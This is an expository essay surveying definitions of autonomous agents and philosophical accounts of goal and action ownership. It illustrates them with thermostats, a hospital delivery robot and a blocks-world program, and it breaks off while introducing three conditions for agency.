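# What makes an artificial agent's goals and actions its own

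## What the standard definitions of an autonomous agent say and leave open

An autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of goals. The term became common in the 1990s in artificial intelligence, robotics and artificial life (the study of life through models and machines that imitate it). Researchers have applied it to animals, mobile robots, programs that tidy a computer's files, and simulated creatures. For most of these, the origin of the goals is easy to explain (an engineer wrote them in, or natural selection favoured the animals that had them), but it is much harder to say what would make a goal the system's own.

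The difficulty is familiar from human life. A person can spend years pursuing an ambition that someone else planted in her by manipulation, and it is then an open question whether the ambition is hers. Goal ownership is whatever relation makes a goal the system's own and not merely one it serves. (This is not legal ownership.) Action ownership is the relation that makes a piece of behaviour something the system does, as opposed to something that happens in it or to it. Several of the standard definitions of an autonomous agent use the word "own" with little explanation.

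### One definition, clause by clause

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) asked how a software agent differs from any other computer program. They reviewed ten definitions then in circulation, found no general agreement, and wrote their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and is part of it. The system senses the environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense in the future.

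Because the definition requires an environment, a system can be an agent in one setting and not in another. A robot whose only sensors are cameras may be an agent in a lit room, but it stops being one in the dark. To sense and act in the intended sense, a system must not need anyone else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output. "Over time" means that the system keeps running instead of waiting to be called afresh for each job. The condition about future sensing requires that what the system does now affects what it senses later. Franklin and Graesser interpret "agenda" broadly, to include both evolved drives, as in humans and animals, and goals "designed in by some other agent", as in software.

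Franklin and Graesser use a payroll program as their standard example of something that fails their definition. With some stretching, its input can be described as sensing and its output as acting. But the wages it calculates this month would not normally affect the data it receives next month, and after each run it "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. A thermostat does meet the definition. It senses a room's temperature, and its only action, switching the heating, changes the temperature it senses a few minutes later. This continues all winter. Franklin and Graesser concede that this result is strange, and accept it as a risk of offering any definition. A bacterium also meets the definition, because it senses chemicals in the water around it and swims, which changes the chemicals it meets next, and it keeps doing this for as long as it lives.

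The payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally affect what it senses later and because it doesn't run continuously. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that watched the typing and corrected it on the fly might well pass. Franklin and Graesser don't ask whose agenda the program is pursuing in either case. They come closest when they remark that treating all the meeting-scheduling programs at one site as a single agent would require stretching the notion of its having its own agenda. Even then, their doubt is about whether the programs form one system.

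Suppose the payroll program is changed so that it starts itself on a certain day each month, a variation that Franklin and Graesser raise against a rival definition. Suppose it also reads the balance of the account it pays from and holds back some payments when the balance is low. Its payments now affect what it will read next month, so it meets the letter of their own definition of an autonomous agent. But the goal of paying the staff still belongs to the firm, and is no more the program's own than it was before.

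The printed version of *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* adds a partly mathematical scheme for describing any given agent. Let X be the set of possible states of the environment, let E(t) be its state at time t, and let T: X → X be the rule that takes each state to the next. Since the agent is part of the environment, its actions are part of T. If there is only one agent, T divides into A, the updates caused by the agent's actions, and P, all other updates. A sensor passes on only some of the coordinates of E(t), so sensing is a projection, π, and the agent senses π(E(t)) at time t.

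For the thermostat, E(t) would include the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the state of the boiler. The projection π keeps only the room temperature, A switches the boiler, and P covers the warming of the room and heat loss through the walls. The loop condition then means, fairly exactly, that A must affect the coordinates of later states that π keeps, either directly or through P.

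The scheme has two further headings, drives and action selection, but it doesn't describe them mathematically. Franklin and Graesser write that every agent has built-in drives, which evolve in living agents and come from a designer in robots and programs, and that specific goals serve these drives. The notation therefore covers everything the thermostat senses and does, but it has no symbol for the thermostat's agenda or for what would make that agenda its own.

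### How other definitions treat goals

The least demanding of the well-known definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that every program qualifies if the environment may be whatever provides input and receives output. The definition also doesn't mention goals. Russell and Norvig introduce them later with the rational agent, which picks the action it expects to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. Somebody has to choose this standard of success, and an agent can do very well by it without having had any part in the choice.

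Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. A goal may be an end state to reach, a reward to maximise, or an internal need to keep within a "viability zone", as a robot might have to keep its battery from running flat. These kinds of goal work differently inside the system, and the distinction is useful because an internal need is much more like hunger than a destination typed in by a user is, but a designer can install any of them.

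Maes calls an agent autonomous if it chooses its own movements in response to what it senses, and chooses them well enough to serve its goals. She contrasts such agents with older AI programs, where a human operator described one problem at a time and then carried out the program's answer. An autonomous agent has to work out for itself which problem or goal to take up next. One of her examples is a robot vacuum cleaner, which may stop cleaning to recharge without being told when, but the goal of cleaning came with the machine. A year later, in *Artificial Life Meets Entertainment* (1995), Maes included the designer's role in the definition itself, saying that autonomous agents realise "a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed".

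In the earlier paper, Maes also allows that a goal may be a pattern in what the agent does, with no single structure inside the agent that corresponds to it. She describes a wall-following robot in which one module steers towards the wall when the robot is too far away and another steers away when it is too close. The robot follows walls reliably even though neither module has that function. Whether following the wall is the robot's own goal therefore depends first on whether the robot has that goal at all, or whether it is only a useful description for an observer.

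Randall Beer's *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995) uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, to model an agent and its environment as two coupled systems. Each influences how the other changes, so behaviour is generally their joint product. Beer's definition requires an autonomous agent to have a body, to interact with its surroundings continuously over a long period, and to be "designed to satisfy internal or external goals by its own actions" (quoted in *Autonomy*, a survey of the field by Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007).

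Beer's definition mentions "internal or external" goals, but the distinction does little to narrow the definition because either kind of goal is enough to qualify. It is also not clear whether an internal goal must arise inside the system or can simply be stored there, as a thermostat's set temperature is. In Franklin and Graesser's definition, "own" describes the agenda, which raises the problem of goal ownership, while in Beer's it describes the actions, which raises the problem of action ownership.

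The word "designed" is awkward too. Beer meant his class to include all animals, which no one designed, so the word must either cover natural selection or be dropped. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes the same sentence but replaces "designed to satisfy" with "[that pursues]". The change makes the definition fit animals better, and it removes the only word that implied a designer.

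Beer's theory has a similar gap. Beer says that an agent fits its environment when the two develop together in a way that satisfies a given constraint. The constraint might be staying alive for an animal or finishing a job for a robot. The mathematics can be the same in both cases, and the theory does not explain where the constraint comes from.

### The case for leaving the question open

These omissions may be deliberate. Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from programs with a definition that covered the broadest class of agents, which others could restrict as needed. They compare this to topology, where a mathematician defines a very general kind of space and then picks out narrower kinds by adding properties. They expected the definition to fail in borderline cases, and thought the class it defined was too large to be useful without further restrictions. They also quote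 with approval Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and does not divide the world into agents and everything else.

A condition on the origin of goals would have hindered that purpose. If an agent's goals could not come from a designer, the definition would exclude every ordinary software agent, the class that needed defining. The condition would also divide artificial-life agents, whose drives may be evolved or designed. Two simulated creatures could behave identically in the same simulated world even if one's drives had evolved there and a programmer had written the other's. An engineer who wants to describe or improve them has no reason to put them in different categories.

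This defence seems right, since people can sort software without a theory of goal ownership. But it also means that the word "own" can mean little in the definition, because an agent's own agenda is just the agenda that drives it.

Franklin and Graesser take that reading to its limit with an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells him. On their view, he acts autonomously both when he consults George and when he obeys, because both actions come from his own drive. They use this example to explain that their definition doesn't mention autonomy because acting on one's own agenda is already acting autonomously. They admit that he is a borderline case, but the problem is more serious than that. If a drive to obey is enough to make obedience the agent's own agenda, then every agenda that moves an agent is its own, and the word "own" adds nothing to the definition.

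Franklin and Graesser list nine properties for sorting agents more finely. Every agent on their definition is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous. The other five properties are optional, and they are communication, learning, mobility, flexibility and a believable "character". Because flexibility, which they gloss as having actions that are not scripted, is optional, a system that follows a script exactly can still be an autonomous agent. None of the nine properties concerns where an agent's goals came from or whether they matter to it, although the framework has room for a condition of ownership.

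### Three questions the definitions leave unsettled

A thermostat's set temperature comes from whoever turned the dial, and a bacterium's tendency to swim towards food comes from natural selection. Neither system chose its goal. If goals that came from outside a system could not be its own, the bacterium's goal would not be its own either, and nor would many human drives. Franklin and Graesser avoid this problem by treating the two cases alike. Anyone who wants to treat them differently needs to explain why a goal set by natural selection belongs to the bacterium while a goal set by a person does not belong to the thermostat.

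A separate question is whether anything is at stake for the system. When a thermostat fails, the people in the house get cold but the thermostat is unharmed, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) describes the corresponding design problem as how to build a system for which features of the world are significant from its own perspective, and not only from that of the human designer or observer. Froese and colleagues had already concluded that words like "purpose", "agenda" and "concern" in definitions of an autonomous agent are mostly "rather loose metaphors". Their example is a remark in Franklin's earlier book that any autonomous agent, human or thermostat, has one overriding concern, which is what to do next. Their conclusion is hard to dispute for the thermostat, but it doesn't settle the matter for more complex machines,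 because calling a concern metaphorical presupposes some account of what a literal one would be.

The standard definitions also give little help in deciding which of a system's behaviours are its own doing. Barandiaran and colleagues complain that most of them rest on intuitive notions of sensing, action and goal, so nobody can use them to decide whether a doubtful case is an action. They ask, for instance, whether the tremors of a patient with Parkinson's disease count as agency. In a contribution to Edge, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman wrote that physics contains only happenings and no doings, yet a bacterium, which is just a physical system, acts on its own behalf. He asked what a physical system must be to do that. He was not sure, but suggested that it must be able to replicate and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle.

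The patient shows why the questions should be kept separate. She has goals, and a great deal is at stake for her, but most people would hesitate to call the tremor something she does. In other cases, the answers combine differently. *Understanding Intelligence*, a textbook on building intelligent agents, uses the Fungus Eater, an imaginary robot from a scenario by the psychologist Masanao Toda. The robot can find and collect uranium ore, and it lives on fungus. If its fungus store runs out, it dies, so in that respect it is more like the bacterium than the thermostat. But collecting the ore is its makers' project. One could also imagine a program that writes a list of possible goals and picks one at random each morning. Its goals would, in a real sense, come from inside it, but nothing would be at stake for it whichever one it picked.

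### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomous" tends to hide these questions because people use it for two different things. In engineering it usually means independence from supervision. In examples collected by Froese and colleagues, one roboticist used the word for robots without a tether, which carry their own power and computing on board, and another required that agents function without human intervention, supervision or instruction. Some usage is broad enough to include a remotely controlled Mars explorer. An agent can be independent in this sense even if somebody specified every movement in advance, and two other roboticists in the survey objected that such an agent "can hardly be said to be autonomous".

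The older meaning of autonomy is self-government, from the Greek for "self" and "law". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes two components, the independence of one's deliberation from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself, which is the core. Philosophers commonly attach two kinds of conditions to that capacity. Competency conditions include rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions require that the desires one acts on be in some sense one's own. The engineers' tests are roughly tests of competence, so a robot can pass them all without anyone having considered whether it meets the authenticity conditions.

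An agent can be autonomous in either sense without being autonomous in the other. *Understanding Intelligence* explains that the Fungus Eater is too far away for remote control, so it must be autonomous in the engineer's sense, but that doesn't settle whether it governs itself. A prisoner is supervised all day and may still govern herself. Franklin and Graesser similarly observe that a person in jail has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous. The agent who obeys George doesn't govern himself, even though nobody has to guard him or call him, because he goes and fetches his orders himself.

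Smithers, in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, calls the use of "autonomy" in AI and robotics weak and varied, and contrasts it with the term's use in biology, philosophy and law. Froese and colleagues are more conciliatory and propose keeping two senses of the term. Behavioural autonomy concerns how stably and flexibly a system deals with its environment, while constitutive autonomy concerns whether the system produces and maintains its own organisation. Constitutive autonomy is one candidate for what self-government could be in a creature that cannot reflect, though it is very different from what moral philosophers mean by autonomy.

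Two families of theory that take self-government seriously are called "constructivist". Cognitive constructivists, including the interactivist and enactive schools, hold that an agent builds its goals and its world through its own activity. Kantian constructivists hold that practical principles have authority because a reasoning agent constructs them and gives them to itself, an idea Christine Korsgaard developed from Kant. On some cognitive accounts a bacterium could plausibly own its goals, but on the Kantian account it lacks the reflection needed to give itself a principle.

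## Goals given by a user, adopted, or generated by the system's own motives

Franklin and Graesser treated any agenda that drives an agent as the agent's own. Work on agent architecture, the arrangement of parts that turns what an agent senses into what it does, offers a stricter test that involves looking inside the system to see where a goal came from. The goal belongs to the system if one of the system's own motives, such as a need for power, generated it, and to the user if a user typed it in.

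### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno formalized this answer in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995). They used Z, a specification language based on set theory, to describe three tiers, each a special case of the one below it.

The bottom tier consists of objects. An object is a pair (A, C), where A is a set of attributes, which are features that something could perceive, and C is a set of capabilities, which are actions the object can perform. An agent (A, C, G) is an object that also has a non-empty set of goals G, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. An autonomous agent (A, C, G, M) is an agent that also has a non-empty set of motivations M.

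A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate goals and that affects how the agent satisfies them. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of greed. Greed doesn't specify a state of the world to achieve, but someone who is greedy enough may form the goal of robbing a bank, and greed is then the reason for that goal.

These definitions require very little of an agent. A cup unused on a table is only an object. It becomes an agent when somebody fills it with coffee, because it then serves that person's purpose, and it would also be an agent if somebody used it upside down as a paperweight. The cup has a goal only in the sense that a person ascribes one to it. Luck and d'Inverno accept this and don't require an agent to be intelligent.

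The cup can't be autonomous because it can't generate goals, but a robot might be. Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot motivated by achievement (attaching tyres to car bodies), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally the achievement motivation generates goals of attaching tyres. When power runs low, the robot may replace such a goal with one of recharging, and if it has worked so long that it risks overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing. They call this robot autonomous because it generates its own goals in response to its circumstances and nobody imposes them.

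On this scheme, anything with a goal is an agent, even if the goal belongs to someone else, but an agent owns a goal only if its own motivations generated it. A thermostat is therefore an agent but not an autonomous one, because the temperature it maintains is the householder's goal and it has no motivations that could generate another.

### Taking on someone else's goal

Autonomous agents often do what others ask, and it isn't obvious whose goal they are then pursuing. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues proposed that an agent adopts another's goal, or a norm, only if it believes that doing so will help it achieve goals it already has, as summarised in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015).

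Under this rule, a request can only give the agent a belief that someone wants something done. The agent then considers what doing it would achieve, and adopts it as a goal only if it would serve a goal the agent already has. Suppose a woman asks her neighbour to water her plants. He might agree because he expects the favour back, or because he likes her and wants her to be happy. The rule allows both motives, since her happiness is already one of his goals, but it doesn't allow him to adopt her goal if doing so serves none of his own.

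This means that an agent cannot acquire final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, by adopting them, because an adopted goal is always a means to another goal. Final goals must either be there from the start or arise in some other way. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi suggested that an agent could form them by evaluating actual or imagined states of affairs against its drives. But as Botelho and colleagues point out, the drives must already exist.

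### An order and a low battery

Suppose a hospital delivery robot receives an order to carry a box of dressings to the fourth floor. The trip would use 8 per cent of the battery's capacity and the battery is at 12 per cent, but the robot has a power motive that generates the goal of recharging whenever the charge falls below 15 per cent. It goes to the charger first and delivers the box an hour later.

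In Luck and d'Inverno's terms, the robot's power motive generated the goal of recharging, while the goal of delivering the box came from the dispatcher. The delivery would count as the robot's own goal only if one of the robot's motives generated it when the order arrived, perhaps an achievement motive defined as completing deliveries. For Castelfranchi, the order is information about what the dispatcher wants. The robot can adopt the delivery as a goal if it already has a goal that the delivery would serve, such as completing as many orders as possible. If the dispatcher's software writes the delivery straight into the robot's list of goals, the robot hasn't adopted anything, even if it then drives the same route.

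The robot had enough charge for the trip, so the order gave it no reason to recharge. If the battery had been at 5 per cent, a robot that could plan competently but had no power motive would also have gone to the charger, because it couldn't have reached the fourth floor otherwise. Recharging would then have been a means to the dispatcher's goal. Cancelling the order on the way to the charger would distinguish the two robots, because the one with the power motive would carry on and the other would have no reason to.

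The appeal to motives correctly describes a real difference in architecture, but it is less clear that this difference makes a goal the robot's own. The hospital also wants the robot charged, and an engineer installed the power motive for that reason.

### Programs that work out what they were doing

Luck and d'Inverno begin with a system that has motives, and Castelfranchi with one that has goals, but Botelho and colleagues tried to begin with neither. They hold that simple organisms and computer programs are both rule-following systems, whose behaviour is determined by the forces or instructions acting on them. They set aside whether such a system really has goals and focus on whether it comes to see itself as having them. If it does, events can have "first-person meanings" for it, in the sense that it recognises how they bear on its goals, and Botelho and colleagues then say that it has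 concerns about those events.

One agent operated in the blocks world, an old AI test domain in which a program moves blocks around a table. The table had four positions and held three blocks, A, B and C. One component of the agent, the executor, stacked the blocks with A on B and B on C. It followed its program and had no representation of a goal. Another component, the observer, sensed every state and every action. The agent did the task from all 120 possible starting arrangements, and the observer's algorithms then processed the records of these runs.

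The method for finding goals is simple. It assumes that each run stops once the agent has reached its goal, so it takes the facts that hold at the end of each run, discards those that never change, and keeps whatever all the runs have in common. If Fᵢ is the set of changeable facts that are true at the end of run i, the goal is

G = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ F₁₂₀.

The intersection contained only the facts that A is on B, B is on C, and A is clear (nothing is on top of it). It left out the position of C because the stack could stand on any of the four positions. By similar comparisons the observer worked out what each move requires and changes, and that B must be on C before A goes on B. It could then explain individual moves. In one run the agent took A off B and put it on the table, and the observer explained this partly by saying that it cleared B, which the next move required.

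Botelho and colleagues simplified the problem in several ways. Every run succeeded, the observer could recognise the final state, moves always had the same effects, and the sensors missed nothing. They also admit that "A is clear" isn't really a goal, because it is true whenever the three blocks are in the right stack. The method can't distinguish a program's goal from conditions that always accompany it. They suggest that an agent could run experiments to tell them apart, but they had not built this.

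Botelho and colleagues planned a third component, the adopter, which would make the discovered goals shape the agent's later behaviour and would eventually produce feelings about what happens. They implemented only a small part of it. In the run just mentioned, the executor used four moves where three would do, because it first put A on B and then had to remove it. When they gave the discovered goals and action descriptions to a planning algorithm, it produced a better sequence. They did not attempt the feelings. They claim only that the agent has "cold" concerns, meaning information about what bears on its goals, and say that full first-person meanings would require it to feel something.

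The title's phrase "concerns of their own" overstates what this experiment shows. A programmer wrote the executor to build that stack, so the goal the observer discovered was the programmer's. A second program applying the same method to the same 120 records would have found the same goal, and nobody would conclude that the goal had become the second program's own. Botelho and colleagues could reply that their observer is part of the agent whose behaviour it explains, and that the explanation can then guide that behaviour. But this reply depends entirely on adoption, the step they mostly left for later. Castelfranchi's rule shows why that step is hard. If the agent has no goals to begin with, adopting a discovered goal cannot serve an existing one, so somebody has to build the adopter to take up whatever the observer finds.

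### Who installed the motives?

The hospital robot's power motive raises a general problem for the view that a goal is a system's own only if one of the system's motives generated it. If that motive must also be the system's own, then another motive must have generated it, and so on without end. If the motive need not be the system's own, it is hard to see why a goal needs a motive behind it, because the engineer who installed the motive could just as well have installed the goal.

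Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations partly to stop a regress in where goals come from. A cup gets its goal from a person, but a robot might get its goal from another robot, which got it from a third. The chain has to begin somewhere, and on their account it begins with an autonomous agent, which generates goals from motivations that don't derive from anyone else's.

This explains how goals enter the chain, but it doesn't show that the agent at the beginning owns its motivations. Their own example suggests that it doesn't, because the tyre-fitting robot's achievement motivation is simply a disposition to attach tyres to cars, which is the job the factory bought it for. A designer can turn almost any assignment into a motive, and the robot then counts as autonomous even though its behaviour hardly changes. Franklin and Graesser's agent whose only drive is to obey George would count as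 autonomous for the same reason.

A defender of motives can argue that a goal is less plausibly somebody else's if nobody foresaw it. An engineer who installs the goal of being at the charger at noon has settled what the robot will do at noon. If she installs a power motive instead, the robot's goals will depend on the battery, the traffic in the corridors and its other motives, and some of those goals may surprise her. This argument has some force, but it makes ownership depend on how well the engineer can predict the robot, so the robot would own its goals less if she used a better simulator.

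Another defence is that human drives come from outside too, and a hungry person's wish to eat is still hers. Botelho and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier proposal by Esteves and Botelho, in which a program would grow all its parts from a pre-programmed "zygote". The objection was that somebody had written the zygote, whereas an animal's zygote results from the evolution of its species together with its environment. Botelho and colleagues answer that living things don't create all their own processes either, since the lowest-level ones depend on physical forces that no organism made.

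These arguments show that an outside origin isn't enough to keep a motive from being a system's own, at least if it makes no difference whether a designer or natural selection supplied it. But they don't show that a goal belongs to a system because a motive generated it. The hungry person's wish to eat may well be hers for some other reason, such as what would happen to her if she didn't.

### Nobody left in charge

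In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, which is mainly about personal assistants that run all day and have to judge for themselves whether to act, Ferreira (2026) defines autonomy without regard to where an agent's goals came from. An agent is autonomous when nobody holds an operative mandate over it. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of someone, the principal. The principal creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it, and the agent's behaviour on the principal's behalf originates from it. Ferreira writes Jₜ for the mandate at time t. The agent is autonomous if Jₜ = ∅ and delegated if Jₜ ≠ ∅.

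An autonomous agent's goals can come from any source. The agent may have generated them, its maker may have built them in, or somebody may have given them to it permanently. One of Ferreira's examples of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, although somebody presumably chose the game. A self-driving car is not autonomous, however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Ferreira also distinguishes authority over an agent's goals from ordinary ownership, which means keeping the system running and being able to shut it down. An agent can be autonomous even if its owner can shut it down, as long as the owner keeps no authority over what it pursues.

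This account avoids the regress because ownership depends on whether anyone still has authority over how the agent pursues its goals, not on who installed its motives. The account needs to be tested on cases where authority might not determine who owns a goal, starting with an abandoned thermostat.

Ferreira discusses a thermostat in normal use. The person who sets it gives it a task to perform on her behalf and can change or clear the setting at will, so the setting is a minimal mandate. If she leaves the house for good and nobody takes it over, the thermostat may still go on switching the boiler all winter. It is hard to call a mandate in force when nobody is left to revoke it, so this one has presumably lapsed. If the lapse of a mandate were enough for autonomy, the thermostat would have become autonomous when she left.

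Ferreira's classification applies only to agents. An agent must have standing intent, perceive its situation, appraise what is significant in it, select among permitted behaviours, and receive feedback that leads to revision. A thermostat is never an agent, because it appraises nothing. Ferreira calls it a delegated system while it is in use and an unmandated system once it is abandoned.

That result depends on the thermostat's simplicity, so a more capable machine is a useful second example. Suppose the hospital robot meets all five conditions, and one night the hospital closes and everyone with authority over the robot leaves. The robot keeps collecting boxes and taking them to the fourth floor. It was a delegated agent and is now an autonomous one, which in Ferreira's terms pursues "its own goals", even though nothing inside it has changed. It would be strange if the deliveries became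 the robot's own goal because the people who wanted them had left.

A supervised person presents the opposite difficulty. A trainee surgeon operates under a consultant, who assigned her the case and can overrule her or take it away at any moment. This looks like an operative mandate, so she is a delegated agent. But she may want the patient to recover as much as the consultant does, and she would want it if the consultant weren't there. Ferreira could answer that the mandate covers only what she does on the consultant's behalf and that her wish for the patient's recovery is no part of it. That is a reasonable answer, but it concedes that a goal can be hers while someone else has authority over how she pursues it. (A prisoner seems to come out as autonomous, since the guards control him but he doesn't act on their behalf.)

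Retained authority therefore looks like the wrong relation for deciding whether an agent's goals are its own. It is much better suited to deciding who must answer for the agent's behaviour, which is closer to Ferreira's main concern. The principal must answer for it while a mandate is in force, and the current owner must do so when there is none. Responsibility therefore shifts on the night the hospital closes, even though the robot's goals stay the same.

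### Grading autonomy by the user's role or by who sets the goals

Other recent accounts treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and they name five levels after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who plans and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work, and at level 3 a consultant who gives feedback and direction. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it gets stuck or needs consent for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise intervene.

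Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels of autonomy with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The goal is the user's at every level, even level 5, where the agent plans, researches and writes the whole report alone. The scale thus measures behavioural autonomy, and moving up it does not make a goal the agent's own.

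Feng and colleagues want developers to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and separately from how capable the agent is. Their proposed test looks for the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate. Their use of "autonomous" conflicts with Ferreira's. They call the level 5 agent "fully autonomous", while Ferreira would probably call it delegated, since the user authorised the report and the agent is writing it for the user. Ferreira's answer is uncertain because the user's only remaining control is the off-switch, and Ferreira distinguishes shutting an agent down from revoking its mandate.

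In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) grades autonomy by whether an agent can set its own goals. An agent with weak autonomy uses its own judgment to choose and carry out actions but gets its goals from outside, while one with strong autonomy sets its own goals and values and acts on them. By this standard, the report-writing agent has only weak autonomy at level 5.

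Yamada also lists the functions each grade requires. A system that can perceive, remember, describe its situation and move is merely reactive. If it can also weigh perceptions and memories together to select an action, it has weak autonomy. Strong autonomy also requires self-modification, which lets the system rebuild its other functions, including the one that evaluates actions, and so change its goals.

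Haidemariam, in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, makes the bolder claim that "agentic" AI systems already form, maintain and revise goals. The argument is theoretical, and its conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a goal. An agent that keeps rewriting its task list while it works on a user's request is forming and revising goals in one sense, but every task may still be a means to what the user asked for. Strong autonomy in Yamada's sense would require the agent to set or revise the goal that the tasks serve.

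Even then, something has to guide the revision, or the system is no better placed than a program that picks its goals at random. If the system uses its present standards of evaluation to choose new ones, whoever wrote the present standards still has a large influence on what comes next. Yamada supports the view that intelligence could develop without externally set goals if the value function, the measure of how good a situation is for the system, is "appropriately designed". But this raises the same problem as the installed motive, because whoever designs the value function decides what the system will treat as an improvement, including in its goals.

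## When a movement counts as the system's own action

A hospital delivery robot can drive itself down a corridor, or a porter can switch it off and push it. It reaches the ward either way, but the journey seems like something the robot did only when it drives itself. This difference doesn't depend on who chose the destination, so a theory of where goals come from doesn't explain action ownership. Most philosophical work on action ownership began with people, who can usually explain why they moved as they did.

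### Acting for a reason

The standard account comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person's reason for doing something is also a cause of her doing it. The reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that what she is doing is of that kind. In Davidson's example, someone comes home and flips a switch. He wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it, and this desire and belief cause his finger to move. If he had stumbled and hit the switch with his elbow, the light would still have come on, but the movement would not have been caused by such a desire and belief.

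The man also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. Davidson treats flipping the switch, lighting the room and alerting the prowler as one action under several descriptions. In *Agency* (1971), he held that an event is a person's action if the person did it intentionally under at least one description. So alerting the prowler is the man's action, although he didn't mean to do it. The stumble isn't his action, because there is no description under which he did it intentionally.

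*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains that for Davidson, beliefs and desires are attitudes towards contents that can be true or false. Having them requires the concepts of truth and falsity, which require language, so he concluded that only human beings are agents. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards food is not acting, and neither is the delivery robot. One could relax this requirement and let a goal and a map in the robot's memory count as its desire and belief. But the causal part of the theory has another difficulty, which would affect the robot too.

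In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement, and they would also have explained it if he had let go on purpose, but the movement wasn't his action. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the movement in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

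A causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman acted when he fired the gun, so the only doubt is whether he killed the victim intentionally. The climber is the harder case for action ownership because it isn't clear that he did anything.

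What happened to the climber could also happen to a robot. Suppose its software has the goal of putting down a box and calculates that opening the gripper will achieve this. The calculation overheats the processor, a safety circuit cuts the power to the arm, and the gripper falls open. The robot's engineer would say that the goal caused the release, but not in the way she designed it to. That answer is good enough for repairing the robot, but it defines the right way for a goal to cause a movement by what the designer had in mind, so it does little to settle whether the movement was the robot's own.

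### Guidance while the movement is under way

Harry Frankfurt rejected the causal account in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He argued that any mental states said to cause an action could also cause a mere bodily movement, so the difference between the two must lie in what happens during the movement rather than before it. On his view, a movement is an action when it is under the agent's guidance as it takes place.

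Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, even if no adjustment occurs. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene. The climber's loosening grip was not guided in this way, because he would not have shaken the rope free if it had snagged between his fingers.

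A movement can adjust to changing conditions without being an action. A person's pupils widen to compensate as the light fades, but this isn't something she does. A mechanism inside her guides the movement, and Frankfurt distinguishes this from guidance by the person.

His best-known example applies the distinction to a spider. When a spider walks along the ground, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider gets just as far, but the movements merely happen to it. A spider doesn't deliberate and presumably has no reasons in Davidson's sense. Frankfurt concluded that human action is a special case of something much more widespread, and that a theory of action shouldn't rely on concepts that don't apply to spiders. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes the related criticism that the philosophical tradition has taken human intentional action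 as its model, which has made it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of action.

When a porter pushes the robot, the movement is not the robot's own, just as a spider's leg movements are not its own when a boy pulls its legs with strings. When the robot drives itself, its controller corrects for a slipping wheel or a slope in the floor, so the movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense. It is harder to say whether the robot guides the movement or a mechanism inside it does. When a person's pupils respond to light, we can distinguish the reflex from the person. In the robot's case, there may be nothing to contrast the mechanism with, and Frankfurt gives no general test for when guidance belongs to the whole system rather than to a part of it.

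Some defenders of the causal account have added guidance to it. John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), requires the agent's mental states to control the movement through feedback as it happens, which handles the case of the climber well. But this requirement also assumes that we already know which feedback belongs to the agent and which to a part of it.

### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions for a system, as a whole, to be the source of what it does, without requiring that it have reasons. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The system must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings (individuality), be the active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction according to its own norms (normativity).

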